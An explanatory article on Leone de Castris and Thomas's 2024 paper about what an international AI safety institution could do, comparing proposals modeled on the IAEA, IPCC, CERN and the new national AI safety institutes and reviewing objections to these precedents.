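# Leone de Castris and Thomas on what an international AI safety institution could do

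## The debate over an international AI safety body, 2023 to mid-2024

An international AI safety institution would be a body backed by many states that works to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It might test AI systems, fund research, write standards or help governments agree on rules. In August 2024 Arcangelo Leone de Castris and Chris Thomas, then researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, set out what such a body could do in their paper *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*. Companies, academics and think tanks had already published dozens of designs for such an institution, many based on the institutions that govern nuclear power, aviation or climate science.

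### Why governments looked beyond their borders

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, makes much of the case for international action. It begins with harm that crosses borders. A chatbot that helps someone make a dangerous chemical, or a model that writes malicious code, is available far from the country where a company built it. National regulation may therefore fail to protect people even inside the country that passes it. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of essays and case studies, gives the example of a system that engineers build in one country and someone misuses in a second, while the harm occurs in a third.

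States may also undercut one another. A government that regulates strictly can fear that its companies will lose ground to those of a laxer rival, and Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation were already making this argument. This problem is harder than the first, because a shared standard may be enough if every state wants safe AI and only lacks the know-how, but somebody has to check on states if they gain by cheating. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a short summary of the paper, therefore suggests an institution that encourages good practice and might even monitor compliance.

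The last worry was unequal capacity, both between countries and between governments and companies. Many societies lack the computing power, training and even the internet access to benefit from AI. Rich governments, meanwhile, could not judge the technology for themselves. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations (structured tests of a model's abilities and behaviour) took place inside the leading companies, and outsiders could not verify the results.

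The world may not need a new organisation. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of the proposals, Maas and Villalobos listed three alternatives: strict domestic laws that also have effects abroad, existing international law applied to AI, and existing institutions adapted to it. They chose to study new institutions, but warned that states had recently preferred to extend old arrangements and sign nonbinding agreements instead of treaties.

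### What existing bodies had produced

By mid-2024 several of those old arrangements had begun to address AI. Klein and Patrick described the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had its AI Principles, and the G20 had also declared principles. The G7 had gone into more detail. In October 2023, under its "Hiroshima Process", it released guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD then began work on a way to monitor how adopters applied the code.

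UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, had the widest reach. All 193 of its member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The United States rejoined the agency in 2023 but had not endorsed the text by March 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was negotiating a treaty that would be the first binding international agreement on AI. In March 2024 the treaty was still a draft, and negotiators disagreed over whether it should cover private companies.

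Although these texts share a vocabulary of "trustworthy", "transparent" and "human-centered" AI, Klein and Patrick doubted that the agreement went very deep. China and Russia had accepted UNESCO's statement that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, but the recommendation has no enforcement mechanism. Leone de Castris and Thomas considered the frameworks important first steps but thought the world still lacked a standing international process for identifying and assessing potentially harmful AI capabilities.

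### The proposals of 2023

The most often cited model for filling such a gap was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a human-level general system. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the idea workable. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and individual countries could follow.

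UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. The proposal was narrower than the nuclear comparison suggests. The agency would concentrate on existential risk, and models below the threshold would face no licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of the systems then on the market to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so in effect it asked for light regulation of its own products and strict control only of systems that nobody had yet built. Altman and his co-authors left open who would set the threshold and why rival states would admit inspectors.

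That July, Ho and colleagues started from the tasks. They listed eight functions, meaning jobs for an institution to do, regardless of which institution does them. Four concern science and technology: doing safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips.

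They then grouped the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does on climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, somewhat like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them, as the Gavi partnership does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would bring together researchers, computing power and companies' models.

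They saw problems with their own designs. The latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. International standards take a long time to write, and frontier models are outdated within a year. A Collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with useful technology. A Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies where they could study new systems directly, and those companies might refuse to share their models with the project.

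The paper describes forms of monitoring that range from mild to strict. In the mildest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter form, an outside body checks whether each country has adopted and enforced the right rules. In the strictest, inspectors visit large data centres. Stricter monitoring gives more assurance but makes agreement harder to reach, which is a large part of why the idea of an "IAEA for AI" faced difficulty.

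Proposals had multiplied, and Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 of them into seven models. For each model, they recorded the precedents that advocates cited and the objections that critics had raised or might raise.

| Model | Precedent often cited | An objection in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | AI researchers lack the open data and the decades of earlier assessments that climate scientists had |
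| Political consensus and norms | OECD, G7, G20 | Broad groups reach weak agreements, and narrow ones may leave out China |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states need a reason to join |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | States are unlikely to accept such intrusive oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
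| Joint research | CERN | Outside access to advanced models creates a risk of leaks |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities |

Enforcement drew an especially large number of proposals. One early paper in the review called for an AI control agency that its authors considered equivalent to a world government. Another suggested that in extreme cases the UN Security Council could back an agency's rules with force. There were few proposals for emergency response and few critiques of them. The count of 49 therefore reflects writers' interests more than what states would accept.

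Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (October 2023) asked for much less in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted an IPCC-like panel that would regularly assess what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what risks follow. It would cover only safety and security and avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority. Its members would protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

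That last provision is central to the design. The panel was to be free of commercial bias, yet it would depend on firms for much of its evidence, and its seven proposers included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The panel would give up power in exchange for access, but the proposal could not settle whether that access would be good enough without the power.

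Governments adopted a looser version of the idea within days. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the participating countries agreed to a report on the state of AI science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government said the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Thirty countries collaborated on the first edition, which appeared in May 2024. Klein and Patrick saw a resemblance to the IPCC but called the arrangement ad hoc because it had no set procedures or permanent organisation behind it.

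### From analogies to functions

The two works closest in approach to the August 2024 chapter stopped looking for a single institutional model. Microsoft's 2024 volume grew out of a workshop it held at its headquarters in October 2023 with experts on aviation, nuclear power, climate science, particle physics and finance. In the foreword, Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton concluded that the question should be "less about which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about which functions AI requires.

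Microsoft named four functions: monitoring and managing globally significant risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. It matched these to three desired outcomes, which were control of the most serious risks, compatible national rules, and broadly shared benefits. One function can serve several outcomes. Common standards, for instance, help contain dangerous systems and spare companies from conflicting national requirements.

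The volume gives an example of such a conflict. The US government required developers to notify it when they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the EU presumed a "systemic risk" from 10^25, a tenth as much. Microsoft wanted national safety institutes to agree on thresholds and tests. It also proposed that governments license the firms that supply computing power for AI. Microsoft sells worldwide, so it has an interest in compatible rules, but as a large seller of computing power it would itself have needed a licence.

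According to the same volume, there are two historical models for arranging the functions. A single institution can accumulate them over time, as the IAEA did, or a web of institutions can divide them up, as happened in global finance. Klein and Patrick forecast the second for AI, in the form of a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no single body above the rest. It would have to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security.

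Their reasons were mostly political. Different tasks need different members. A UN forum may suit general principles, while a few like-minded states can move faster on demanding standards. Much can also be done without a treaty. Their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, an informal arrangement the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Banks tend to do less business with countries on its blacklist, which puts pressure on countries well beyond its membership to meet its standards.

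Leone de Castris and Thomas also contrasted AI with the nuclear technology that the IAEA oversees. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large programmes that are hard to hide, whereas most AI technology apart from the most advanced chips spreads easily. The threat of mutual destruction also pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards restraint, while the United States and China were racing each other on AI in 2024.

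Klein and Patrick named the main weaknesses of a regime complex. Bodies duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a dissatisfied state can seek a friendlier forum or set up a rival. Splitting functions among bodies can also destroy a bargain like the IAEA's, in which states accept safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) and get help with peaceful nuclear power in return. Ho and colleagues imagined a similar trade for AI, with access to advanced systems as a reward for joining a governance regime. That reward is much harder to use if one body controls access and an unconnected body monitors compliance.

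### The first AI safety institutes

While this argument went on, Britain and the United States each set up a national AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds safety research. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it took its new name in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced the American institute during the summit.

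The UK AI Safety Institute's jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its planned tests covered misuse in areas such as cybercrime and biology, effects on society, the strength of a system's protections, and signs that people might lose control of it. By February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun testing some models before their release. By May it had more than 30, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (the institute has since changed its name). It had also published results from tests of publicly available models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

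The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which shaped its first tasks. It was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could evaluate models. It also had much less money. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, put its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen.

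Neither institute had regulatory powers. The UK government stated that its institute was "not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Access to models depended on pledges. The leading companies had promised access to the earlier taskforce, and ministers hoped they would extend that promise. This made cooperation quick and friendly, but it also left the institutes dependent on the goodwill of the companies whose models they tested. Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts already worried that the institutes might not be impartial.

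In April 2024 the two bodies formed a partnership. According to a UK ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), one of its aims was international standards for AI safety testing. In May, the US Department of Commerce announced plans for a wider network of such institutes (*U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Each institute still answered to its own government, however, and countries outside the group had no vote on which models the institutes tested or what they did with the results.

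## What the August 2024 chapter proposed

Leone de Castris and Thomas worked on standards and regulation before turning to international institutions. Leone de Castris trained in law and public policy. According to his speaker profile at GRC World Forums, he supports the UK's AI Standards Hub and contributes as an expert to the European standards that will accompany the EU's AI Act. He was still the Turing Institute's AI governance manager when Influence's *January AI policy update* (2026) covered his study of the UK's approach to AI.

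Thomas led research for the same hub on standards for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. He had also represented the UK in an expert group on AI at the Council of Europe, one of the organisations whose frameworks the chapter describes as insufficient. He is now a policy fellow at the London School of Economics' Data Science Institute, according to the LSE page *Chris Thomas*.

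Leone de Castris and Thomas call the text a chapter, but it seems to have circulated only as a preprint. Hatz (2025) still listed it as a preprint, with no book or publisher, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

### From a gap to a list of functions

Leone de Castris and Thomas start from the existing frameworks' lack of "institutionalised international processes" for assessing potentially harmful capabilities. Institutionalising these processes matters because a declaration that calls for developers to test their models provides no staff to repeat the tests, or to notice the next year that a new model can do something the last one could not. Even the scientific report that came out of Bletchley could lapse if the host of a later summit lost interest.

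To work out what could fill the gap, Leone de Castris and Thomas looked at international safety bodies in neighbouring fields and at the new AI safety institutes in the UK and the US. From these they drew up a list of concrete functions that could be performed internationally, and grouped them into three domains: technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and policymaking and governance support.

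Leone de Castris and Thomas take what they call a modular perspective, treating an institution as a bundle of functions that governments can separate, then recombine or share among several bodies. Ho and colleagues had also started from functions, but they went on to match each one to a possible institution. Leone de Castris and Thomas do not take that step. They write that creating a new body is "not the only way forward" and that the point of taking institutions apart is to see what tools are available.

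The chapter's two kinds of evidence were far from equal, because the older bodies have decades of experience and the institutes had barely opened. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) dates the launch of the American institute to February 2024, six months before the chapter, so much of what could be learned from it was still only planned. OMFIF also counted institutes in Canada and Japan, and the four differed in meaningful ways. Britain and the United States were sensible choices because they had moved first, but both institutes depended on the goodwill of companies, so a list drawn from them will lean towards work that companies are willing to permit.

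The chapter's abstract names no older body as a precedent. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, counts the chapter among those that discuss the IAEA as a model. She also groups it with several proposals that combine lessons from the IAEA, the climate panel IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN, the aviation body ICAO and others. She does not specify which proposal used which body, so the IAEA is the only precedent that her review clearly links to the chapter.

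### What the three domains could hold

The domain names are broad. The daily work of the national institutes, CERN, the IPCC and the IAEA suggests what would fit in each, although these matches are illustrations and not the chapter's own list.

Technical research and cooperation would include the safety research the UK institute was already doing and shared tools such as its testing software. CERN is a well-known example of jointly funded research. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the council that decides the programme and budget. CERN runs the particle accelerators, which are too expensive for most countries to build alone, while physicists from universities around the world design and run most of the experiments. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally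 available.

An AI version of CERN could use the same funding formula and spend the money on computing power for safety researchers. CERN's openness would be harder to copy, because a laboratory that learns how a model can help someone make a pathogen cannot publish everything it knows. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can make the model both safer and more useful, so a government may not want to share such research with a rival. As the modular view allows, states could adopt CERN's funding rule without its publication rule, but they might then lose one of the reasons CERN's members are comfortable paying into a common fund.

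The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions, disciplines and gender. The authors work in three groups: one on the physical science, one on the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and one on how to limit it. They meet repeatedly and argue rather than vote, and where they cannot agree, the report expresses the uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood. Outside reviewers comment over several rounds. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The panel has completed six assessments since 1988.

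Assessment of this kind could be classed as research or as support for policymaking, but the bigger problem is that it may not be a single function. Bommasani splits it into producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus. He considers Bengio's international report, whose 2025 edition involved 96 experts, the best synthesis available for AI policy. But he found no established process for forming a consensus, and wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to start one. A government with "scientific assessment" on its list could treat that report as fulfilling it and still lack much of what makes the IPCC useful to negotiators.

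Safeguards and evaluations is the domain closest to the gap the chapter identifies. "Safeguards" is ambiguous here, because in AI it usually means measures that prevent harm or misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the IAEA's safeguards are checks on nuclear material.

The nuclear checks work somewhat like an audit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit, measure the material and compare it with the declaration, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*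 (2025), which defends the IAEA model, contrasts the IAEA with the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, none of which has a non-proliferation regime behind it.

The agency takes a lighter approach to preventing accidents. It publishes safety standards that are mostly voluntary, and it sends experts to review a country's practices when the government invites them. It also helps countries train people and strengthen their regulators. Separate conventions commit states to give early notice of a nuclear accident and to help one another after it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents this mixture of inspection and help as a model that balances enforcement with collaboration.

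One domain could therefore include both testing and inspection, which are very different jobs. The UK institute could test whether a model's refusals held up, with the company's permission. Checking that no state is secretly training a forbidden model would require an agreement between states, a right of entry, and something inspectors can count, such as advanced chips. Sorting functions by subject groups these jobs together, so a reader could easily mistake inspection for testing on a larger scale.

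Policymaking and governance support, which sounds like the mildest domain, would include advice to governments, training for regulators and help with standards. Much of this needs no international institution. Thomas, for example, now advises policymakers around the world on AI regulation, in a project that the UK Foreign Office supports, according to LSE.

Anyone doing this work internationally would serve governments with very different needs. In his 2023 blog post *International trends in AI governance*, Leone de Castris surveyed nine jurisdictions and found four that relied on binding AI rules or were preparing them: Canada, China, the EU and Brazil. He contrasted these "hard" approaches with "soft" ones that avoid compulsory rules, and added that no country is purely one or the other. A ministry drafting a statute wants precise definitions and thresholds, while one that prefers voluntary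 commitments may want only a good set of tests to recommend.

Support can also be more forceful than it sounds. Leone de Castris (2025) explains in *AI Governance around the world* that companies in the EU may choose whether to follow the harmonised standards for the AI Act. But the law presumes that a company which follows them meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies write the voluntary standards, and the legislature gives companies a strong reason to use them. This is probably the best argument for the modular view, because the two institutions share a job that neither could do as well alone.

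Of the seven institutional models in *International AI Institutions*, emergency response and the distribution of benefits are the hardest to fit into the three domains. One could stretch "cooperation" to cover poorer countries' access to AI, or "governance support" to cover emergencies. But poorer countries may care about access more than anything else on the list, and a scheme that treats it as a subheading of research will not appeal to them much.

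### Whether a list can guide policy

Leone de Castris and Thomas mainly recommend that governments look at the functions existing bodies perform and work out which of those functions AI needs, without assuming that this requires a new organisation. In the chapter's abstract, they take no position on who should belong, who should pay, what powers anyone should have or how testers would get access to models.

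That may not matter much for some functions. Two institutes can agree on how to describe a test, or publish their methods, before anyone decides who belongs to a world body. A list also helps a government notice that four organisations are writing principles and none is testing models. The modular view works well if one wants only these things from it.

Listing "set standards" as a function doesn't specify who would set them, though. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three groups that could set safety standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, a group that adds China to the United States and other signatories, and a group open to the whole world. The paper treats these as tracks that could run at once, but they would be unlikely to produce the same standard. Allies might agree quickly on detailed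 tests that China would ignore, while a group open to everyone might settle for something vaguer.

Getting access to information is at least as hard. The IPCC can work from published research because most climate science is public. By contrast, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia 15, and that a review of major developers found they published almost no information on their models' impacts. An assessment body with no right to ask for that information would do a different and much weaker job than the IPCC, even if it copied all the panel's procedures.

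Experts also disagreed about which functions several bodies can share. In the same month as the chapter, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published ideas from its meeting with Oxford's Martin School on how to reach international scientific agreement about AI's risks. The first idea was that no single institution or process could lead the effort. Bommasani accepts that parallel work is generally useful, but not for forming a consensus, because rival processes divide the experts. The two positions are compatible if many bodies gather evidence and one of them eventually states what the experts agree on. But a government would need to know that before dividing up the work, and it could not learn it from the list alone.

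*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an international agency that would develop and monitor safeguards, widen access to AI, and take on its responsibilities gradually. The agency's powers may be the one question that governments can safely postpone. States could start with the responsibilities that nobody fears. The risk is that they never get to the rest, because a state that already enjoys the benefits has little reason to let inspectors in.

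### One test, done three ways

For example, governments might want to know, before a company releases a new model, whether the model would help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Testers would first have to decide how much help is too much. They would need access to the model, preferably including a version without its usual refusals, since someone may later find a way around those. They would give it questions and practical tasks, and compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with an ordinary search engine. Then they would have to report the result to someone who can delay the release.

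A new international agency could hire its own biologists and run the same test on every company's models, wherever the company was based. No single government would control the findings. But states would first have to negotiate the agency's budget, its membership and its right to demand access, and those negotiations could easily outlast the model's useful life. The company would be handing its most valuable product to an organisation whose staff might include citizens of rival countries. The test results could be a guide to making the virus, so the members would have to agree on who could read the details and who would see only the overall result.

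A network of national institutes could start sooner. The United States had announced one, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the think tank CSIS, lists its first members: the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The institute in the company's own country might run the test, since it may already have an arrangement with the company, and the others could check the method. Secrecy would be a problem here too. Oxford Martin School's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* summarises a 2024 workshop where participants discussed how institutes should handle classified material and what they could share.

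Kenya would probably have to take an American or British result on trust. China, which was not among the first members, might not hear about it. If the British testers thought the model was dangerous and the American testers did not, nobody in the network would have the authority to settle the disagreement. For an American model, the American view would probably prevail because the company is in the United States.

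The work could also go to an existing organisation such as the OECD, which has a budget, a legal status and long experience of collecting comparable information from governments. The quickest option would be to ask the company to report its own test results in a common format. That would cost little, but the company would be assessing itself. To run the test itself, the OECD would need specialist biologists, secure computers and rules for handling dangerous information, which would mean building most of a new agency within the OECD. It could instead host a separate group of testers, much as it houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force, whose membership differs from its own. This arrangement would save on offices and administration, but the governments behind the group would still have to persuade the company to let the testers in.

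## How the chapter was received, and the objections to its precedents

The chapter has attracted little attention. The clearest mentions of it are in Hatz's review. She groups it with the proposals that mix several precedents, and also cites it for functions worth taking from the IAEA, such as setting standards, carrying out safeguards and doing technical research. Each time she cites it alongside other works, and she never discusses its argument on its own.

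*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveyed proposals made since 2023. It cited other 2024 papers on international institutions but not the chapter. Most of the proposals it compared would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a list of functions is not much help in choosing that amount.

No government or international organisation appears to have used the chapter. It is a preprint with no specific recommendations for anyone, so it is easy to leave out of a policy paper. It also seems to have received no published criticism, so the best available way to test it is to examine criticism of the institutions it uses as precedents.

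### Objections to the IAEA as a model

Most of the critics in Hatz's review argued against copying the whole agency, so borrowing only some of its functions avoids part of their criticism.

One objection is that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement. This is a serious problem for proposals to copy its inspections, because an inspector who finds a violation needs someone else to act on it. It matters much less for voluntary safety reviews or training regulators, which don't involve punishing anyone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also disputes that the agency has failed. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but they grew into an extensive system, and 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to the agency. He credits it with success at monitoring for violations, which is compatible with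 the criticism that it struggles to enforce its rules.

Another objection is that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Belfield answers that training is a physical process, even though the trained model may be intangible. If 2024 trends continued, he expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Only five to ten companies would matter for monitoring. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three firms, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

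Belfield admits that his case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Hatz adds two difficulties from the literature. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy it without repeating the training. Even people who want to measure computing power disagree about how much should trigger regulation. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

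A tester invited in by a company largely avoids these problems, because it does not have to find the model. But any institution that tests AI models faces another difficulty, because the tests are much less reliable than measurements of uranium. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

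The speed of AI development is a problem for individual functions as well as whole agencies. It affects standards most, as Ho and colleagues warned, and testing less, since testers can examine each new model as it arrives. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that some standards work may have to happen outside the established international standards bodies to save time. If so, giving that work to an existing organisation could be slower.

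Companies are probably the hardest problem for the modular view. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, while private firms lead in AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that an AI version of the IAEA would be more prone than the original to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over the body meant to oversee it. Large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to shape the rules. Splitting up the agency does not remove those reasons, and a small testing body may be easier to influence than a large one. The small number of firms makes them easier to watch, as Belfield says, but it also gives each of them more bargaining power over access.

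The last objection is that governments do not share a view of the danger of AI, whereas they did share one of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will provide evidence about the rest. This is a good reason to start with a function instead of an institution, because testing can begin before states agree and might help them reach agreement. But it will only help if they test for the same things, and Roberts and colleagues found Britain emphasising long-term safety risks while the EU concentrated on harms that were already happening.

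### What a poor analogy can still teach

Hatz replies that the critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. Many of the works she reviewed took concepts from nuclear strategy, learned from failures, or used the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments had once taken such ideas seriously. They were not looking for something to copy, so the comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is worth knowing why.

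The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organisation a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. In a study that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If an AI scheme froze one country's lead, that country's rivals would probably reject it as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

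Jeffrey Ding studied another case relevant to technical cooperation, the American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technologies required the two sides to work closely together and trust each other, because each risked exposing secrets. AI testers from rival countries could probably exchange general methods in the way those countries shared simple safety advice, but running detailed tests on each other's models would be closer to sharing the complex technologies.

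Hatz is right that differences can be informative, but her reply only partly helps Leone de Castris and Thomas. They looked for functions that could carry over to AI, and their abstract mentions no functions that governments should avoid borrowing. Hatz also passes on a warning that there is only one nuclear case and it can't be rerun. Adding the climate panel, CERN and other bodies gives more cases, though each dealt with a very different problem.

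### Why one scientific panel may not be enough

Experts at the Carnegie and Oxford workshop had doubted that any single process could lead the scientific assessment of AI's risks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explained in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that an assessment should be inclusive, fast and scientifically rigorous, but that each of these aims makes the others harder to achieve.

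Including more governments makes them more likely to accept the findings, but it slows the work and leads to more disputes. The IPCC's summaries need approval from 195 governments, and a full assessment takes five to seven years. Critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. For AI, insisting on peer-reviewed research would also exclude much of the newest evidence, which is in company files or unreviewed papers.

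Yoshua Bengio's international report avoided some of these delays by giving its chair full editorial control. But only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. Ireland's representative on its advisory panel objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers may have had little reason to act on the report.

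Pouget and colleagues also looked at two less famous bodies. The UN-linked biodiversity panel, IPBES, is more flexible than the IPCC. It accepts government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as academic papers, and forms working groups as needed. This made its work less consistent, and a 2019 review recommended that it do more to influence policy. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments supply data and comment on drafts but not approve the result. That works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. But AI is changing quickly, and its economic benefits are much of what governments care about.

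Their solution was two reports. The UN, which was then negotiating its own scientific panel, would produce a broad report on benefits and risks every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing the questions.

They found no ideal host for the second report. They thought the network of AI safety institutes was well protected from political disputes but weak on global inclusion, since its members were few and friendly with one another. The OECD had the best record of producing yearly technical reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was independent and inclusive, but its funding was less reliable. They thought a UN-led report was the most viable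 option if there could be only one.

This supports the modular view well, because it shows one function working better when two organisations share it. But the organisations then have to coordinate, and Pouget and colleagues devoted a third of their recommendations to this. The independent report would lose its speed if it had to wait for the UN, but governments that had no part in it might reject its conclusions if the UN relied on it alone. Their proposals were formal agreements, shared advisers and joint events, which sound manageable for two reports, but with a dozen functions spread over eight organisations, somebody would need to spend most of their time on coordination.

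### Which functions need to be international

Almost any function could be performed internationally, but the chapter's abstract offers no test for which ones would benefit from that. A government needs to know which ones would in order to decide where to direct its limited diplomatic effort.

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (November 2024), Dennis, Clare and colleagues named four factors that give states a reason to govern something jointly. Three are close to the worries that first led governments to look abroad: effects that cross borders, companies that can move to a country with looser rules, and governments that lack the capacity to govern alone. The fourth is the need for national systems to work together.

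They applied these factors to nine policy areas. Five showed strong benefits from international action: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of firms that provide computing power, and content provenance (ways of showing where an image or text came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

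Evaluations probably did well because most governments cannot test a model themselves and companies would prefer not to repeat similar tests for every country. Bias is different because a country can often set its own rules for how employers or police use AI, and societies disagree about what is fair.

The result supports the chapter's most important premise, that harmful capabilities need to be identified. It gives less support to Belfield's proposal to make access to advanced chips depend on compliance with an international agency's safeguards, because chip distribution was one of the areas with weaker or mixed benefits. Overseeing the companies that rent out computing power did well, however.

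The nine areas come from the governance of data, computing power and models, so they leave out joint safety research, the first domain in Leone de Castris and Thomas's chapter. One could still apply the four factors to it. Safety research is expensive and its benefits cross borders, which favours sharing the cost. But a researcher can publish a method for others to use without any international institution. The case for a common laboratory would therefore have to rest on the need for expensive equipment or access to models.

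A high score on this test also does not mean states will cooperate. Two rivals might both gain a great deal from testing each other's models and still refuse to allow it.

### Barriers to building something new

Roberts and colleagues, writing a few months before the chapter, explained why such refusals are likely. One reason is rivalry between states, which see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and have no world government to hold them to their promises. The United States restricted chip exports to slow China's progress, and at the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, a Chinese delegate said those restrictions were making cooperation less likely.

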